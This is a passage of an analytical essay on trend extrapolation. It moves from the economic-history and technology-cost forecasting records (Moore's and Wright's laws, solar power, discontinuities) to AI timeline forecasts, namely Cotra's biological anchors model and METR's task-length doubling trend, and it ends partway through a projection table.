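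In his 2020 critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the evidence for continuous acceleration before the Industrial Revolution is too poor to favour it over a one-time change. If he is right, long-run history gives much less reason to expect another acceleration. A reader commented on a forum copy of Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that a master's thesis examining the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 case for the feedback between people and ideas had essentially supported Garfinkel.

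Other authors have found different patterns in the same kind of data. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) treats world output as following a single hyperbola, with no separate stages, until growth fell below that curve in the early 1900s. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) models output as rising roughly with the square of population until 1973, because production per person above subsistence also rose as population grew. Yakovenko finds a sudden change in population growth around 1693 and attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Roodman's test also suggests a break, since his model failed to predict three consecutive observations after 1700.

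Davidson replies with evidence from Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500, as the feedback theory predicts. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times, but there are only five regions, and they differed in many other ways, such as climate and the plants and animals available for farming.

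Davidson also cites as evidence that growth stopped accelerating soon after 1880, just when the feedback between people and ideas broke. This is of limited help, because theories with a single industrial break also predict steady growth afterwards. He concludes that real structural changes happened around the Industrial Revolution, but that this feedback was also important. He concedes that single-break theories give less reason to expect AI to speed up growth.

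The laptop argument withstands these objections because it doesn't rely on data from before 1900. It depends on whether AI can replace people in nearly all work, including running companies and doing original research. If even a few essential tasks still require people, those tasks could hold back the whole economy. Researchers can look for such bottlenecks directly, starting with whether AI speeds up AI research. Their findings would matter more to the forecast than a better estimate of output in 5000 BCE.

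## Moore's law, solar power and the cost of other technologies

Researchers have made thousands of test forecasts using the cost histories of dozens of manufactured products, from transistors to beer, whereas world population and world output each provide only one history on which to test a curve. The results of these forecasts are probably the best evidence on how well trend extrapolation works for technology. They also bear on whether a burst of unusually fast progress fades.

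### Progress with time or with production

Gordon Moore of Intel expected transistor counts to double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = C × e^(−at)

Here C is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and a is the rate of improvement.

In a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing, Theodore Wright related cost to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

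cost = B × X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly costs respond to experience. Under Moore's law, a government that wants cheap solar power can only wait for costs to fall, but under Wright's law it can speed up the fall by buying more panels.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecasts whenever production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. For example, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), the cost of batteries falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grows by 60% a year. A 28% fall per doubling means that w, the exponent in Wright's law, is about 0.47. If cumulative production also grows by 60% a year, each year's cost is 1.6^(−0.47), or 0.80, times the previous year's. The cost therefore falls by 20% a year, as it would under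 Moore's law, and an analyst with only these data cannot tell which law applies.

Moore's law and Wright's law are easier to tell apart when the growth rate of production changes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that Wright's law is easier to estimate when production fluctuates a lot, but production mostly grew smoothly in their data on 51 products. A study cited by Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that the two laws had roughly the same predictive power even when production surged during the Second World War. Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

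The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more as solar power matures. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept expanding at current rates, so the expansion has to slow before then. Moore's law gives a solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible rates of expansion.

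### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, using between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each. They made out-of-sample forecasts from many different past dates. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula from the economist William Nordhaus that combines the two fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they removed it from the comparison. Forecast accuracy differed little between the other formulas and about ten times more between technologies. Knowing how predictable a technology is therefore helps a forecaster more than knowing which law is better. Beer, for example, was unusually predictable.

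Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each forecast, they calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost from six consecutive years of costs, then extended that trend from the last value. They repeated this from every possible starting year and for up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

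Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, after looking at their whole record, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would not last. The test therefore measures the forecasts' accuracy only for technologies that did keep improving, and someone who picks a technology in advance should expect to do worse.

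### Whether a lead over the trend fades

When a quantity is above its long-run line, a forecaster has to decide what will happen to the lead. Under return to trend, the line is fixed and deviations from it are temporary:

log value in year t = start + growth × t + temporary deviation

Under a random walk with drift, each year adds the average growth and a shock to wherever the quantity was the year before:

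log value in year t = log value in year t − 1 + growth + shock

Since every later value includes the shock, nothing pulls the quantity back to the old line, and the forecast restarts from the latest value.

Suppose a quantity doubles every year in the long run. Its trend line is now at 100, but a burst of faster growth has taken the quantity itself to 400. In three years the trend line will reach 800. Under return to trend, the forecast is also 800, so the quantity doubles only once. Under a random walk with drift, it doubles three times and reaches 3,200, four times as much. Neither model assumes that the faster growth will continue. They differ only in whether the quantity stays above the trend line.

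The evidence on technology costs mostly favours the random walk. Farmer and Lafond report that it forecasts better on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods. They also found that a year of fast progress tended to be followed by another, so a technology that got ahead of its trend often moved slightly further ahead before the gap stabilised. Part of this pattern may come from using yearly average prices, which smooths the data. Lafond and colleagues found little sign that costs return to Wright's curve after departing from it, though their data series were too short for the tests to be reliable.

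Solar panels may be an exception. Their prices rose above the long-run trend in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues fitted a fixed line to data up to 2009, so their forecast drops sharply in the first year. Solar costs then fell by around 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, faster than their long-run rate of 10% to 12%, as we would expect if the setback was temporary. Material shortages should fade, because high prices encourage suppliers to produce more.

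The costs of installing solar power in different countries also move back towards a common level. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that about 85% of a country's gap from the world average remains after a year, so half of it is gone in a little over four years. If the lead in the example faded at this rate, the quantity would reach about 1,900 in three years, between the other two forecasts. The two researchers suggest that countries learn from one another. High-cost countries can copy cheaper ones, but this would not return global costs to their trend, because the world as a whole has no one to copy. It is reasonable to expect a return to trend when a mechanism that would cause it can be identified, and a random walk otherwise.

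### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the average squared error of a random-walk forecast. If a typical yearly shock has size 1, it is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The term h is there because a new shock arrives every year. The term h²/m comes from misjudging the average growth rate, an error that adds up over the whole forecast and shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for the fact that the forecaster must also estimate the size of the shocks.

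With only five yearly changes to learn from, a forecast ten years ahead has an average squared error of 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so a typical error is √60, or 7.7 times a typical yearly shock. For the price of solar panels, a typical shock is about 0.15 in natural logarithms. The typical error is then 7.7 × 0.15 = 1.16, so the price could easily be a factor of 3.2 above or below the forecast. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

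| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 1.8 |
| 20 | factor of 8.3 | factor of 2.7 |

Actual squared errors in the test were about twice what the formula gives, because good and bad years came in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by adding one number, which they chose to match the observed errors. That choice guarantees part of the match, but it is still impressive that a single number worked for 53 technologies and nearly every forecast length from 1 to 20 years.

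Their own forecast for solar panels has held up so far. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and their central forecast implies about $0.30 for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at $0.26, or slightly less in 2013 dollars.

### Official and expert forecasts of solar power

Many official forecasters did much worse, usually because they expected progress to slow. For example, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) found that projections from the large models climate researchers use to compare energy policies had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, when they actually fell by around 15% a year. Over ten years, costs fall by 23% at the projected rate and 80% at the actual rate. Some modellers also assumed a minimum price for solar power, and real prices repeatedly fell below it. Recent projections are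 much closer to the trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that most of the remaining gap comes from modellers starting with out-of-date prices.

Expert judgement had a similar bias. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checks past forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. Some forecasts came from interviews or surveys of experts and others from Moore's and Wright's laws. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were usually closer. But the laws' forecasts were still too pessimistic for most of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models beat experts in general, because the comparison covered few technologies and forecasts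 of at most ten years. Costs in related energy industries also tend to move together, so the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests.

Experts may avoid predicting steep falls in cost because such forecasts can sound absurd even when they are correct. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that anyone who predicts an 80% fall in cost within ten years risks ridicule, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

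A better way to use expert knowledge may be to have experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customisation it needs, and have analysts turn those ratings into a learning rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes this method. When researchers checked it against past costs of solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

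Forecasts of solar installations have a more mixed record. For years, the International Energy Agency projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that new installations would level off almost at once. Astral Codex Ten uses these projections as an example of expecting an S-curve too early. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond contrasted one of the agency's most optimistic scenarios, in which solar panels generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple extrapolation in which solar power supplies 20% of all energy by 2027. They warned that production strays from exponential growth more than costs do.

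Both numbers now look wrong. Solar panels met around 9% of global electricity demand in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). Electricity is only part of energy use, so the extrapolation for 2027 was far too high. But SolarPower Europe expects capacity to more than double by 2030, which would bring solar close to the agency's 2050 figure about twenty years early.

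The long-predicted slowdown in solar installations has begun, and forecasters who had learned not to expect one would have missed it. Annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026. By October 2026 it had cut that forecast to 584 gigawatts, 11% less than was installed in 2025 (pv magazine, *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026).

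China installs more than half of the world's new panels. Another firm, GlobalData, attributes most of the decline to China's switch to market-based electricity prices, according to pv magazine's *Global solar installations face first annual decline in eight years* (2026). Nobody could have predicted from past installations alone when China would change its policy. Fitting an S-curve does not solve this problem. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) examined several energy models, including S-curve models, and found cases where overfitting and selective use of data had led to unreliable conclusions.

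### Trends that stopped

Computer chips show how one trend can end while a closely related one continues. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from then until 2018 fell within their forecast range. Processors' clock speed, the number of cycles they run per second, also rose exponentially for decades. It nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, at a few billion cycles per second, because faster chips produced more heat than cooling systems could remove. Designers kept adding transistors but used many of them for extra processor cores.

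The airspeed record shows the risk of extrapolating a recent acceleration. The record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it by a wide margin. It then rose by 129 miles per hour a year until 1976. At that rate it would have reached about 8,600 miles per hour by 2026, but it is still around 2,200. A forecast that assumed a return to the older, slower rate after 1976 would also have been too high, at 3,000.

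A falling total cost can hide a part that isn't falling. The cost of wind turbines has dropped by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have shown no long-term decline. One likely reason, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, is that turbines became cheaper per unit of power partly by getting bigger, which made them harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a forecast extrapolated from the total cost alone would miss.

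### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump ahead of its past trend. The research group AI Impacts searched for such jumps to help judge whether AI might improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

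AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 12, or 32%, had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events caused these jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its earlier trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Even in this sample, each trend had a large, clear jump only about once every thousand years on average.

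Whether a trend shows large jumps depends a lot on the indicator. Large jumps, including less clear ones, occurred in 11 of 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship. They occurred in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

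Whether a technology appears to jump ahead of its trend also depends on the curve assumed for that trend. The tonnage of the British navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times, but never jumped that far ahead of a hyperbolic one.

Two of the case studies concern AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading approach to recognising images, did not cause a jump of that size in error rates either. But AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare AlexNet with, too few to establish a trend.

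Some breaks permanently change the rate of progress, which models that assume a return to trend or a random walk with constant drift do not allow for. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of space launches has fallen faster with experience since about 2010. Its central forecast assumes that the amount launched will keep growing at its average rate since then, and the paper also tests averages over the past 10 and 30 years. Forecasters have to judge whether the older data still describe the same process, because the fitted curve cannot show this.

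### What AI has in common with these technologies

The computing power used to train AI models has grown exponentially for more than a decade, as production did for most of the technologies in these studies, so it is hard to tell whether AI improves with time or with the resources developers put into it. If spending slows, a chart of ability against years may bend while a chart of ability against computing power stays straight.

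AI resembles solar panels in some ways and wind farms in others. Anyone who has a model can copy it at almost no cost, and developers learn from one another's methods, so an ability that is expensive today may soon be cheap everywhere. But data centres need land, permits and power connections, which are harder to standardise. If the costs of these do not fall, they could slow AI progress, just as installation slows the fall in the cost of wind power.

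Measurement is a more important difference. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product today as in 1980, but Farmer and Lafond warn that even television sets are hard to compare over time because their quality has changed so much. The closest equivalent in AI is the price of doing a fixed task to a fixed standard. Forecasting that price successfully would not show that the same method can forecast a score for general ability.

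AI data also cover only a few years, and Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger yearly shocks. For a quantity that doubles every year, their fitted line gives a typical shock of 0.55 on the logarithmic scale. A forecast three years ahead, based on five yearly changes, would then typically be off by more than a factor of five. In the earlier example, the return-to-trend and random-walk forecasts differed by only a factor of four after three years, so a single later measurement would often fail to show which was right.

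## The biological anchors report: from computing trends to a date for human-level AI

In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She had no long record of AI approaching human level to extrapolate, so she extrapolated the computation available for training AI. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s.

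Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology as a guide to estimate how much computation the training would need, then estimated how much computation developers could afford each year. Her forecast was the date when they could afford the required amount.

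### Estimating the computation needed

Researchers measure training computation in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 of them. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this question has several possible answers, which Cotra called anchors.

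The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the number of operations performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. To estimate it, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm. Her median estimates for the two anchors differ by a factor of 10^13.

Her other anchors start from the brain's processing speed. Cotra assumed that an AI would do as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and would need enough experience to set all its parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The amount needed depends on the "effective horizon length", roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, but one that learns to run a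 company might wait months. Cotra used short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium horizons (up to 12 days) and long horizons (up to 32 years), and regarded the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. For the genome anchor, she assumed a long horizon but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

### Finding where the lines cross

Cotra assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years and the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual way to combine these trends, which is to multiply actual computation by the gain in efficiency. The product is called effective computation. With a halving time of two and a half years for algorithms,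 it grows each year by a factor of

1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (price) × 1.32 (algorithms) = 2.46

The time until the lines cross is then

years = log(computation needed / computation affordable now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Under the medium-horizon anchor, training the model takes 3 × 10^34 operations, 10^11 times as many as GPT-3 took. If training compute grows by 0.391 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches that requirement in 11 / 0.391, or 28 years, which gives a date of 2048. The table repeats the calculation for each anchor's median. The last column uses a later estimate of the actual growth rate, a factor of 10.7 a year.

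| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed | Date, growth of 2.46 | Date, growth of 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2032 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2044 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2055 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2065 | 2037 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. At her growth rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation needed moves the date by only 2.6 years. An error in the growth rate matters more. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the other trends stay the same, the medium-horizon date moves from 2048 to 2035.

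This simplified version leaves out a burst of spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and her limits on later growth, such as a cap on spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her aggressive and conservative settings gave medians of 2040 and 2090. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, another forecaster put different parameters into the same model and concluded that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period.

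### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help to automate everything else. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this makes the forecast about two and a half years earlier in the simplified model.

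Cotra attributed these changes mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. None of them simply raised her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, although she expected growing investment to speed up research. A commenter asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI helps with AI research. In his version, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the inputs to software research rather than being fixed. Each doubling of those inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and AI systems add to the inputs as they become able to do more of the work.

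Davidson's central estimate was that an AI able to do every task in the economy would need 10,000 times as much effective computation as one able to do 20% of them. At Cotra's growth rate, developers would take about ten years to achieve that increase. With AI doing a growing share of the research, they would achieve it sooner, and most of the acceleration would come near the end. This feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

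### Which inputs grew as expected

In his February 2026 reassessment, Alexander no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. He took his figures from John Croxton's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective computation had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, the product of 3.6 for actual computation and 3.0 for algorithms. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected a total of 3.6, but Cotra's assumptions multiply to about 2.5, and Croxton gives the same figure for Davidson's model. Over ten years, growth by a factor of 10.7 a year rather than 2.5 produces more than two million times as much effective computation.

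Cotra's trends for spending and price were close to what happened, which is impressive for a forecast made before the boom in data centres. Actual computation grew faster than she forecast, partly because developers ran each training job for longer, which she did not allow for. The comparison is slightly unfair to her because she expected spending to grow faster before 2025 than afterwards.

Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. The later estimate is 200%. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. The computation needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because it did not yet exist, so researchers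 could not work on it directly as they could on a narrow test like image recognition. She acknowledged that this estimate was weak and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

Her adjustment caused less of the error than the measured trend did. A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year, still far below 200%, and using it would have moved the medium-horizon date only to 2042. The trend was a poor guide because it came from matching a 2012 image classifier, which was easy by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less computation. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

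Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models now agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, which range from a little under threefold to about fourfold a year. But they may not measure something separate from computation. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that save more as training runs get larger. If developers stopped making training runs larger, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow as well. A forecast that multiplies the two trends as if they were independent would then overestimate both.

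Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Better input trends alone would not have produced that date. When Croxton changed only the growth rates, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the computation needed from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, which would have moved the date to 2032 without any change in growth. With both changes, a central run of the model reached full automation in late 2028, and his average across scenarios was about 2030.

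The lower threshold rests on Croxton's judgement that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion. This agreement is not an out-of-sample test, and 2030 has not yet arrived.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the whole approach in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, does not determine how much an AI will need, because engineers will not build AI the way nature built brains. He thought comparing brains and AI by their power consumption would be just as uninformative. He expected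 new methods to change the computation required unpredictably and, on balance, to bring human-level AI sooner than Cotra forecast.

Yudkowsky also argued against the idea that algorithms only multiply the value of computation. If they did, engineers using 2006 methods could have matched any AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation, which he found absurd. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) collects several replies. Carl Shulman argued that computation had grown far more than the number of people working on AI and had driven most past progress, partly because researchers find better methods once they have the computers to test them. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm benefits from more computation only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly allow the gains to continue.

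Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, used evidence from chess to compare hardware with software. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than 1,000-fold, so hardware seems to matter more. But the old programs could not reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, and by that measure software matters far more. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had the same problem, since how much less computation newer methods need to reach an old standard is weak evidence of how much they help at the frontier.

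Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast from power consumption seriously too, if power were a good measure of useful computation. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms and defends a more modest use of the method. If researchers can train a transformative model by brute force once they have enough computation, the date when they can afford that computation is a rough latest date for the model, and a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. This defence is reasonable, but it does not support treating 2050 as the most likely date.

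So far, Yudkowsky has been right about the direction of the error, though not clearly for the reason he gave. Alexander argues that no new method has replaced the scaling of neural networks, and that the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra expected. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping them would hardly change her result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that averaging doesn't help if the method of choosing anchors is unsound, and that an estimate dominated by nematodes should have cast doubt on the rest. The cancellation depends on which anchors Cotra included, so it is weak evidence that her central estimate is right.

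David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this mostly on comparing natural systems with engineered ones, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would give nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Even at the slow rate of progress Cotra assumed, algorithms become 256 times more efficient in 20 years, so the same estimate cannot be right for 2000, 2020 and 2040.

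### From computation to ability

The model combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that effective computation will keep growing. Analysts can measure spending, prices and the size of training runs every year, and assess whether companies have the money, chips and electricity to continue. Such forecasts can work, as Cotra's did for spending and price, but they can fail badly when the data come from one narrow task, as hers did for algorithms.

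The other claim is that a certain amount of computation will produce a transformative model. A longer record of computation cannot establish this, however regular the trend. Scaling laws help somewhat, but they do not specify how small a model's error must be before it can run a company or make scientific discoveries. Cotra relied on an analogy to the brain instead. Croxton relied on an estimate of how much research AI could already do and on Davidson's assumption about how much harder the remaining tasks would be.

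The pace of progress in AI ability can also change without a matching change in training computation. Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning" models, which do more computation while answering a question. Epoch AI finds that its index of general ability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. The 2026 reply to Alexander says that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter there argues that extra computation at the time of use soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which would limit how far this approach can go.

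Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by extrapolating a measure of ability, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. They then don't need to convert computation into ability, but they still have to decide what score would count as transformative.

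## METR's task-length trend and the dispute over the shape of the curve

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can finish. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since shortened, and researchers disagree about whether growth will stay exponential, level off or become faster than exponential.

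### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which begins by timing people on tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

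Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

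*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Models usually complete the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

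To find the trend, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out and fits a straight line:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 / b, and two models are enough for a rough check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-2's horizon at two seconds in 2019 and GPT-5's at about three hours in August 2025. The horizon therefore grew 5,400-fold, or 12.4 doublings in 78 months, so each doubling took a little over six months.

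One reason METR gives for measuring task length is that AI agents seem to have more trouble with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill each step requires.

### The 2025 trend and the January 2026 revision

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

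In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after. For the longest period, METR combined the new estimates with old ones for the earliest models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
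| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth was faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but revising the tasks made it look even faster. METR's estimate for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The revision therefore shortened the doubling time between the same two models from 188 days to 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

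Other evidence also suggests that growth sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI finds acceleration in several measures of programming and mathematics.

### Projecting two years ahead

The projection starts from METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. This was the longest horizon METR had measured as of 20 March 2026. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon doubles 24/7 ≈ 3.4 times in two years, which multiplies it by 2^3.4, or about 11. The table repeats the calculation for the faster rates and for both ends of the interval.

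| Doubling time | Growth in two years | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 57 hours | 129 hours | 710 hours |
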